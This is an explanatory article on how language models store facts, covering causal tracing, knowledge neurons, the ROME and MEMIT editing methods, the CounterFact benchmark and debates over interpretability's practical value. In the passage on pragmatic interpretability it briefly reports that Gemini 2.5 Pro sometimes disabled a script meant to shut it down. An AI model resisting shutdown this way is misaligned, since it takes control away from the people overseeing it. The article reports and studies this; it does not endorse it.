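# Does knowing where a language model stores facts help to correct, train or trust it?

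## How a language model recalls a fact and what it means to locate one

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts the model's weights, which now usually number in the billions, until its predictions improve. In the process, the weights come to store a great many facts that nobody entered one by one. Even a GPT model from 2019 will continue "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Some of the stored information is wrong or out of date. When the weights hold nothing about a subject, the model will often make up a fluent answer anyway, which researchers call a hallucination.

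Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such networks, including where they store facts. Localisation means finding which parts of a model (layers, neurons, weights or directions) are responsible for a given fact or behaviour. Someone who knew where a model stores which city the Space Needle is in could perhaps correct it there without changing the rest, focus training on that part, or inspect it before deciding whether to believe an answer. Retraining a whole model is expensive and can have side effects. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, therefore count targeted repairs among the most useful things interpretability could deliver, though they concede that these are not yet fully practical.

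### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and one prompt is enough to show how a transformer works. The model first cuts "The Space Needle is in the city of" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Needle" may become "Need" and "le"). For each token it looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the model's layers work on it in turn. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in many of the early experiments, has 48 layers. Each takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, express this with an equation:

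$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the layer's attention part adds and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what its MLP part adds. Since the final vector is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component put into it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and manipulating model components, call this additive structure critical for such analysis, because it lets researchers break a prediction down into the contributions of individual components.

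Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head working at the last token, "of", scores every token up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions contain to the last position. The head uses one set of matrices to compute the weights and another to determine what it copies.

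A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. At "Needle", the model can use "The Space" but not "is in the city of", so what it adds to the vector there cannot depend on what the prompt goes on to ask. The same vector has to serve for a prompt about the tower's height or its architect.

The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes the vector at each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream.

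After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "of" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The tower's name enters at "Needle" and the model has to produce the city at "of", so something in between must link the tower to the city. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. They exist only while it processes this text, whereas the weights are the same for every text.

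### MLP layers as key-value memories

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, that the MLP layers supply that link. Leaving out some details of scaling, the output of an MLP layer for an input vector $x$ is

$$m = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Each neuron $j$ has two vectors of weights, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The product $k_j \cdot x$ measures how well the input matches the key, and the non-linear function $\sigma$ suppresses poor matches. When the match is good, the neuron fires and adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. In the idealised picture, some neurons have keys that match "the Space Needle" and values that push the stream towards Seattle, or towards towers and World's Fairs. Geva's group found that individual keys did respond to recognisable patterns in text. The patterns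 were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as a shared last word, and more topical in the higher ones. Many recent models add a gating matrix, but this picture of matching and retrieving is still the usual starting point.

Meng and colleagues apply the same idea at a different scale. They treat the second matrix of the MLP layer, $W$, as one associative memory that has to satisfy $WK \approx V$ for many keys and values at once. A key here is the whole pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces, so a fact lies in how the matrix responds to that pattern and need not belong to any particular neuron. Two researchers could agree that a given layer holds the Space Needle's city and still disagree about whether any single neuron stores it.

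Researchers still disagree about whether a single neuron is a sensible place to look for a fact. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for this. Almost no neuron in the last layer of one old image model made sense when inspected, but 99 to 100 per cent did in a model with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. The essay extends the claim to most neurons in language models of up to trillions of parameters, though it presents all of this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, looking for facts in single neurons is more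 sensible than most researchers have assumed.

### The stages of recall

When a memory adds "Seattle" at the position of "Needle", the information still has to reach the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Geva and a different group of colleagues studied how it gets there in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They blocked attention between chosen positions in chosen layers and checked how the prediction changed. If blocking attention from "Needle" to "of" in some range of layers ruins the prediction, then the model needed information that passed between those positions in those layers.

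In this account, recall has three stages. First, at the last token of the subject, the earlier MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector, most of them irrelevant to the question. Second, information about the relation, here "is in the city of", reaches the final token. Third, attention heads at the final token use that information to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. The earlier MLP layers can be called fact-lookup layers because they add the subject's attributes to the residual stream before later parts of the model turn them into an answer.

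The account fits the restriction on attention well, because a model that has to process "Needle" without access to the question can do little except add many attributes and select among them later. But the account is a simplification. Geva's group also found that the extracting heads often contain links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so attention stores some of this information as well as retrieving it.

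Where a language model stores facts may depend on its model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared the contributions of attention and MLP modules across architectures. In GPT-type models, the early MLP layers mattered most, as expected. In models based on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, the factual associations were more concentrated in attention. Most of the well-known work on locating facts used GPT-2 XL and its relative GPT-J, so the support for editing MLP layers is firm mainly for models of that type.

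### Causal tracing

Much of this work relies on causal tracing, an experiment that Meng and colleagues introduced in its present form in 2022. Researchers damage the input, repair one internal activation at a time, and measure how far each repair restores the correct answer. They run the model in three ways for each fact.

1. In the clean run they give it the ordinary prompt and record every activation, along with the probability $P[o]$ of the right answer $o$, "Seattle".
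2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of those vectors, enough to hide which landmark the prompt is about. The probability of the right answer is now $P_*[o]$.
3. In the corrupted-with-restoration run they add the same noise but force the model, at one token and one layer, to use the vector from the clean run. Everything after that point runs normally.

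The total effect of the corruption is the drop from the clean run to the corrupted one:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of one state is the part that comes back when the researchers restore that state alone:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 when noise hides the subject. The total effect is the difference, 0.922. If restoring the clean vector at the last subject token in some middle layer raises the probability to 0.5, that vector has an indirect effect of 0.499, more than half of the total. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of how much each vector restores the answer's probability.

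The effects are smaller on average than in this example. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng's group found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the best single state in the middle of the network recovered 8.7 points, a little under half. That state was in layer 15, about a third of the way up, at the last token of the subject. States near the output at the last token of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then. The discovery was the early site, where restoring only the MLP contribution recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring only the attention contribution recovered up to 1.6.

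The noise erased the landmark's name along with everything that follows from it. Restoring a vector at "Needle" therefore gives the model back the subject's identity as well as any attributes it has already looked up, and the basic experiment can't separate the two. A follow-up experiment partly separates them. The researchers froze the MLP contributions at the subject token at their corrupted values and then restored clean states as before. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states higher up worked almost as well as before. So a clean vector from a low layer helps only if the MLP layers above can process it, while one from a higher layer already contains what they would have added. Freezing attention produced no such difference. This seems to be the paper's best evidence that the middle MLP layers look up attributes of the subject.

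Causal tracing is a form of output tracing, which here means any localisation method that scores a component only by its effect on the final answer. Components that retrieve the fact score high, but so can components that only pass it along or turn an attribute already present into the word "Seattle". The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the fact.

### Three things called localisation

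Researchers say they have located a fact when they find the weights that store it, the activations that carry it, or a signal that indicates whether the model has learned it. Papers don't always separate these, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

A language model's stored facts are in its weights, so the natural way to test where a fact is stored is to change some of them. The edit succeeds if changing a small set of weights makes the model answer "Paris" when asked, in any phrasing, where the Space Needle is, while its other answers stay the same. Meng's group developed the editing method ROME partly as a test of this kind. Peter Hase and colleagues argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a successful edit proves less than people have assumed. It doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the edited location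 is necessary, or that no other location would work better. An edit may well change the answer at a place that had no part in producing the old one. Meng's group themselves conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers, and if so, a successful edit at one layer is only weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

Causal tracing finds activations that carry a fact. A vector at "Needle" in layer 20 can encode Seattle because weights in layer 12 put that information there. Once the vector is found, it can be added to or subtracted from while the model runs, but the change lasts only for that run. Correcting the fact permanently requires finding the weights that produced the activation, which causal tracing does not do.

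The signal of knowledge is a different kind of object, because it need not contain "Seattle" anywhere. It might be a direction in activation space along which familiar and unfamiliar names differ, or correct and incorrect answers. The usual instrument for finding one is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. In the simplest case the researcher takes the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token for each of many statements, labels each statement true or false, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

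$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The model's own weights stay as they were. The researcher then checks the probe on statements it did not see in training. If it does well, the activations contain information that goes with truth. That doesn't show that the model makes any use of the information, and the probe may have picked up something that merely tends to accompany truth in the data, such as how famous the subject is.

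*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports that probing, and even causal analyses, can yield plausible-looking explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found statistically significant brain activity using the standard analysis. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a probe, the obvious check is to train the same probe on an untrained network.

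### What researchers want from interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much practical value a finding about a model's internals should have. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that the progress of that ambitious programme, including their own work, had disappointed them. They now recommend choosing a concrete task that gives feedback and trying the simplest methods first. In one of their cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that its instructions conflicted, and reworded the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, so the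 team did not need to examine its internals.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking personally rather than for the team. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger and the pragmatic methods to print statements scattered through a program, because a debugger exposes wrong assumptions all at once. Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future models that differ a lot from today's, and that progress towards it can be measured. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, while newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, though in models built to be easy to read. One reply under the post called full human understanding unattainable,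 because models inherit the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it. Facts are the clearest example of that detail, so the objection has some force here.

Anthropic's team has since moved in the pragmatic direction too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a shift from decomposing whole models towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people catch less by reading what they write. Another is that investigations of real incidents often depend on knowing what drove a model's decision.

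Orgad and colleagues, writing in May 2026, want the field to keep track of what its findings allow people to do, though they accept that exploratory work has to come first and don't expect every study to be useful immediately. They define interpretability work as actionable if it yields insights about a model that inform or guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. Work can be more or less actionable on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how exactly the work specifies the action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how well evidence shows that the action helps. The key-value paper of 2021 rates low on both because it contained no specific recommendation, though it gave later work its direction. Orgad's group rate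 editing methods that grew out of it, including ROME, high on both.

### Comparing with methods that ignore location

An editing method can be precise, well tested and effective, yet work no better than a method that doesn't use any information about where the fact is stored. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers judge their methods too leniently by comparing them mainly with each other. Their criteria for evaluation include comparison with ordinary tools such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which those tools often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour.

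To judge the value of localisation, researchers should compare it with a location-free baseline, the best comparable method that does not use where a fact is stored. The right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to correct a fact can fine-tune the whole model or put the right fact in the prompt. Someone who wants to know whether to trust an answer can look at the probability the model gives it, or prompt the model to state its confidence and check the calibration (whether claims given 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time). A probe that does no better than these methods may interest scientists but does not help the user decide. Any gain should also hold for facts, phrasings and models other than those on which researchers first found it, and the method should leave unrelated abilities intact.

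Training experiments also need a control for how much of the model is changed. Methods that use location usually change only a small part of the model, and changing less can by itself protect the rest. A fair comparison trains an equally small part, chosen at random, on the same examples for the same time. If the random part does as well, the benefit came from changing few weights, regardless of their location.

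## ROME and MEMIT: editing facts where causal tracing points

Meng's group used causal tracing to identify a region of the network, then built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change a fact there. ROME alters part of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) came later the same year and writes thousands of facts into several layers at once. Both methods are old for the field, but researchers still compare new editing methods with them, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) does.

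### Knowledge neurons

An earlier attempt went looking for single neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, worked with BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in sentences and has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every neuron's contribution to the right answer. For a neuron whose normal activation is $\bar{w}$, the score is

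$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

where $P$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has the activation in brackets. The formula looks forbidding, but the integral works out to the probability with the neuron at its normal level minus the probability with the neuron switched off. So this is a form of output tracing. Some high-scoring neurons might just help with grammar, so the researchers kept only those that scored well across most of about nine phrasings of the same fact.

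They found about four neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. The neurons still seemed fairly specific. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations. Switching a fact's neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent.

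To change a fact, Dai and colleagues took the value vector of each of the fact's neurons, subtracted the vector for the old answer's word and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, which is too few for the method to be much use as an editor. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded, so the location clearly mattered.

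Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers, and the researchers examined only the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer. Neurons there may well help turn an attribute into a word after other parts of the network have retrieved it.

### From the trace to a layer

Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL had pointed to an earlier stage, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. If those layers retrieve the Space Needle's attributes, changing one layer's output at that token should change the answer however the question is worded, because the later layers get the city from the same place each time. A change near the model's final output might only make it produce "Paris" after one particular sentence.

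Causal tracing was less precise than the choice to edit a single layer suggests. Restoring one MLP layer's contribution had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, and the effect peaked for the window centred on layer 17 (counting from zero). Some facts also departed from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the token that mattered for recalling Microsoft was "Windows", the first word of the name. But if any middle layer can store any fact, as the group conjectured, the exact choice of layer shouldn't matter much. They edited layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of 28 in GPT-J.

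### Deriving the ROME update

ROME changes only $W$, the second matrix of the chosen MLP layer. Editing such a matrix as an associative memory predates the tracing of facts in GPT. Bau and a different group of colleagues did this with image generators in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), changing one rule in a layer while disturbing the others as little as possible.

To edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ that stands for the subject, the Space Needle, and a value $v_*$ that stands for the new fact.

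The key is the pattern of neuron activations at "Needle", just before $W$ acts on it. The words before the name affect this pattern a little, so the researchers averaged it over 20 short random openings. Leaving out the openings lowered ROME's overall score on their benchmark from 89.2 to 86.1.

The value takes more work. The researchers search for a vector $z$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP layer put it out at "Needle". They use gradient descent to minimise

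$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z[o_* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

Here $o_*$ is the new answer, $p$ the prompt about the Space Needle's city, $x_j$ a random opening, and $P_z$ the model's probabilities when $z$ replaces the layer's output. The first term rewards a high probability for "Paris". The second penalises any change in how the model continues $p'$ ("The Space Needle is a"), so that the model still describes it as a tower. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search produces the vector $v_*$ without changing the model's weights.

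The second term matters because the key at "Needle" is the same whatever follows it in the prompt, so $v_*$ replaces the layer's output for every question about the tower. It has to contain the new city and everything else the layer used to supply. A short prompt such as "The Space Needle is a" can preserve only some of that. When the group edited GPT-2 XL to credit the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

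The remaining step is to find a new matrix $W'$ that maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and otherwise changes as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the keys and values already in the memory. ROME assumes that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit between them, which means that

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The new matrix should minimise $\|W'K - V\|^2$ under the condition $W'k_* = v_*$. The standard technique for such problems introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier) for the condition. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

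$$W' K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this means $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Multiplying by $k_*$ and requiring the result to be $v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$, and the full update is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

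The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model learned in training, but the formula needs only $C$, which measures how often different patterns of activation occur together. The group estimated $C$ from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. An edit took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

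### How an edit spills over

A memory with two-dimensional keys and values is small enough to work through by hand. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the memory returns every key unchanged. Take $k_* = (1,0)$ as the subject's key and $v_* = (0,1)$ as the new value. The old output for $k_*$ is $(1,0)$, so the difference to write in is $(-1,1)$, and the denominator is 1:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

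The edited memory now maps $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$, which is at a right angle to the edited key, keeps its output of $(0,1)$. But the edit also unintentionally changes the output for a subject with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with the edited key, from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$.

In general, the edit shifts the output for any other key $k$ by $p\,(v_* - Wk_*)$, where

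$$p(k_*, k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

In the example $p$ is 0.6, so the second subject receives 60 per cent of the change meant for the first.

The matrix $C$ is there to limit this. If keys in the direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$ are common, $C$ is larger in that direction and the update avoids it. With

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4.24 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 6.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

for instance, the overlap falls from 0.6 to about 0.09. The protection has a price, however. The key $(0,1)$, which the first version left alone, now has an overlap of about −0.64. Two dimensions simply don't leave room to protect both. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 dimensions, which leaves far more room, but the model also has far more than 6,400 facts to protect.

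Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured this overlap between 128 subjects in eleven models. Most values were close to zero, and larger models within a family had less overlap than smaller ones. But every layer of every model had some pairs with a large overlap. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00. When the researchers edited that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gave French for Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning. Another possible explanation is that the names end alike, and in the first layer the vector at the last token contains little information about the rest of the name. If so, editing the middle layers would be less likely to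 cause this kind of confusion, though other pairs overlap there.

### CounterFact and the three edit scores

An editing benchmark has to detect unintended changes to other facts as well as whether the edit worked. An older benchmark, zsRE, consists of question-and-answer pairs and checks for damage with a randomly chosen unrelated fact, which an edit will rarely disturb. Meng and colleagues built a harder one, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. In each record, the edit is meant to make the model produce a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. False statements make a better test because the model gives them a low probability before the edit, so an editing method can't get credit for an answer that was already fairly likely.

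Each record yields three scores. The rewrite score (the paper calls it efficacy) is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score measures the same thing on two rewordings of that prompt. The neighbourhood score uses ten prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as the Louvre when the old answer is Paris, and measures how often the model still prefers the old answer to the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which stays low if any one of them is low. Fine-tuned GPT-J scored 100.0 on rewriting and 96.6 on paraphrases, but it also preferred the new answer on about 90% of the neighbourhood prompts. That gave it a neighbourhood score of 10.3 and an overall score of 25.5.

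All three scores compare only two answers. An edit counts as a success if "Rome" is more likely than "Paris", even if the model would output something else. The neighbourhood test may also be too easy to pass. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a stricter version that puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt.

The results below come from 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each tested with no other fact changed.

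| Method | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Constrained fine-tuning limits how much any single weight can change. KE and MEND each train a second network to convert a requested edit into weight changes. With every rival method, the new fact either did not carry over to other phrasings or spread to neighbours, and with some, both happened. Training KE and MEND on CounterFact raised their paraphrase scores above 95 but lowered their neighbourhood scores to below 7. ROME's neighbourhood score was less than three points below the unedited model's. On GPT-J, ROME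 scored 91.5 overall, compared with 68.7 for constrained fine-tuning.

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from the edited models. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic fluency measure did not detect.

### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

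ROME edits one fact at a time, and its results get worse as edits accumulate. In GPT-J it worked well for up to ten successive edits but deteriorated from 32 onwards. Bringing a model up to date takes thousands of edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) made two changes to the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*.

The first was to solve for all the new facts together. Let $K_1$ contain the keys of the new facts, and let $R$ contain, for each of them, the difference between the output the layer should give and the output it gives now. MEMIT adds to $W$ the matrix

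$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sampled text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that says how much weight the old memories should have. ROME insists that the new fact fit exactly. MEMIT only minimises the total error over old and new facts, so it can stop short. In the two-dimensional example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, it moves the output for $(1,0)$ halfway, to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the overlapping subject receives half as much unwanted change as before. A larger $\lambda$ protects the old facts better at the cost of weaker edits. The researchers used 15,000 for GPT-J.

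MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because several small changes should do less damage than one big one. Causal tracing of 501 facts in GPT-J showed that freezing the MLP contributions at the last subject token made the largest difference in layers 3 to 8, so MEMIT edits all six. For each fact, it first finds a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at layer 8. It then changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current layer 8 vector and $z$. Because the later layers now receive different inputs, it runs the model again before changing layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. Layer 5 closes a quarter of what is left after that, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. If every layer meets its target, all six contribute equally.

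After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J the scores were:

| Method | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

ROME's three scores near 50 are what a coin toss between the old and new answers would produce, so the model had evidently stopped working. MEND had barely changed the model. Fine-tuning had respectable scores, but fluency fell from 622 to 294, a sign of heavy repetition in the model's output. MEMIT kept fluency at 620, and it scored 82.0 overall on the larger GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. MEMIT took over seven hours to make the 10,000 edits, compared with about half an hour for fine-tuning.

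MEMIT also worked for inserting true facts, which is what most people would want an editor to do. With 10,000 real facts from zsRE, it raised GPT-J's accuracy on the edited prompts from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for fine-tuning. After the MEMIT edits, accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 27 per cent. In a smaller demonstration, MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy at naming the constellations of 289 stars from 53 to 86 per cent.

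Those 10,000 edits went in as one batch, but a model in real use would need new corrections every week. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT also gradually damages a model when applied repeatedly. AlphaEdit, a later variant of the update, aims to limit this damage.

### How much did the location contribute?

ROME and MEMIT beat competing methods by wide margins, and both use a location that came from causal tracing. The location may not explain those margins, because both methods also use a carefully constructed update with a penalty for disturbing other keys. Ordinary fine-tuning has nothing like it.

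There is decent evidence that the rough location of an edit matters. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, and performance on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to where the causal trace had peaked. In the MEMIT experiments, editing late MLP layers with a weak causal effect gave considerably worse results than editing the traced layers. These comparisons keep the algebra fixed and change only the location, so they can separate the effect of location from that of the algebra.

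A comparison with attention layers is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the editing method along with the place, using constrained fine-tuning for attention and ROME for the MLP layer. After they edited attention in layer 33, GPT-2 XL completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still described a symbol of France.

Choosing the last token of the subject's name probably didn't require causal tracing. It is the first position at which the model has the whole name, so anyone who knows how attention works in these models might have started there.

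The fine-tuning results also show that the traced layers, though they suited ROME's update, were not the best place for every way of changing a fact. The fine-tuning baselines in the ROME paper were targeted too, since they changed only one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this gave fine-tuning an advantage over changing the whole model. They chose the layer by trying every one on 50 facts. Depending on the type of fine-tuning, the best was layer 0 or 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 0 or 21 in GPT-J, all outside the regions that causal tracing had identified.

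Fine-tuning may also work better than many comparisons suggest. According to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), it has looked weak because researchers trained on the edits one after another, and each new edit overwrote the earlier ones. Shuffling all the edits together and going through them several times, as in ordinary training, brought the success rate close to perfect in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The MEMIT paper seems to have avoided this mistake, but its fine-tuning baseline changed only one layer. Neither the ROME nor the MEMIT paper compared its editor with putting the new fact in the prompt.

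MEMIT's gain over ROME, at least, comes much more from algebra than from better localisation. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that the two methods have the same objective. Both try to preserve the outputs for old keys while storing new pairs, but only ROME requires the new pairs to fit exactly. With one edit to one layer, they perform almost identically, scoring 89.57 (ROME) and 89.51 (MEMIT) overall on GPT-2 XL. The paper also derived a version of ROME that keeps the exact fit but solves for many facts together. This version handled batches of up to 10,000 edits about as well as MEMIT. ROME's collapse after thousands of edits therefore came from applying them one by one.

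MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers, which helped only with large batches and made almost no difference for single edits. Editing a single layer still worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. With larger batches, spreading the edits helped in both models, but not in Llama-2 7B.

Later users have often dropped the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, ran ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without doing its own tracing. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) skipped tracing because Hase and colleagues had found that a fact's traced location does not predict where an edit will succeed. They instead made 1,000 separate edits at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B and chose layer 1, almost at the bottom of the network, because it had the best scores. At that layer,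 ROME scored 100 on rewriting, 98.05 on paraphrases and 85.73 on neighbours. Llama-2 also did best at layer 1, although earlier work had recommended layer 5.

Yoon and colleagues replaced the causal trace with a search that tries every layer and requires no theory of where facts are stored. The search is still a way of choosing where to edit, and they still edit an MLP layer using the subject's key, as in the original method.

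## The GPT-J experiment: does a fact's location predict the best place to edit it?

Meng's group used causal traces averaged over many facts to choose which layer ROME edits. But the traces of individual facts differ, and one may peak in layer 5 and another in layer 18. If a trace shows where the model stores a fact, the best layer to edit should vary from fact to fact in the same way. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and found that a fact's trace was almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed.

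### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues sampled about a tenth of the CounterFact benchmark and kept the 652 facts, roughly a third of the sample, that GPT-J already completed correctly. They ran a causal trace of the MLP layers for each fact. Then they used ROME to replace the right answer with a false one, separately at each of nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, counting from one). ROME usually edits layer 6 in GPT-J, which Meng's group, counting from zero, called layer 5.

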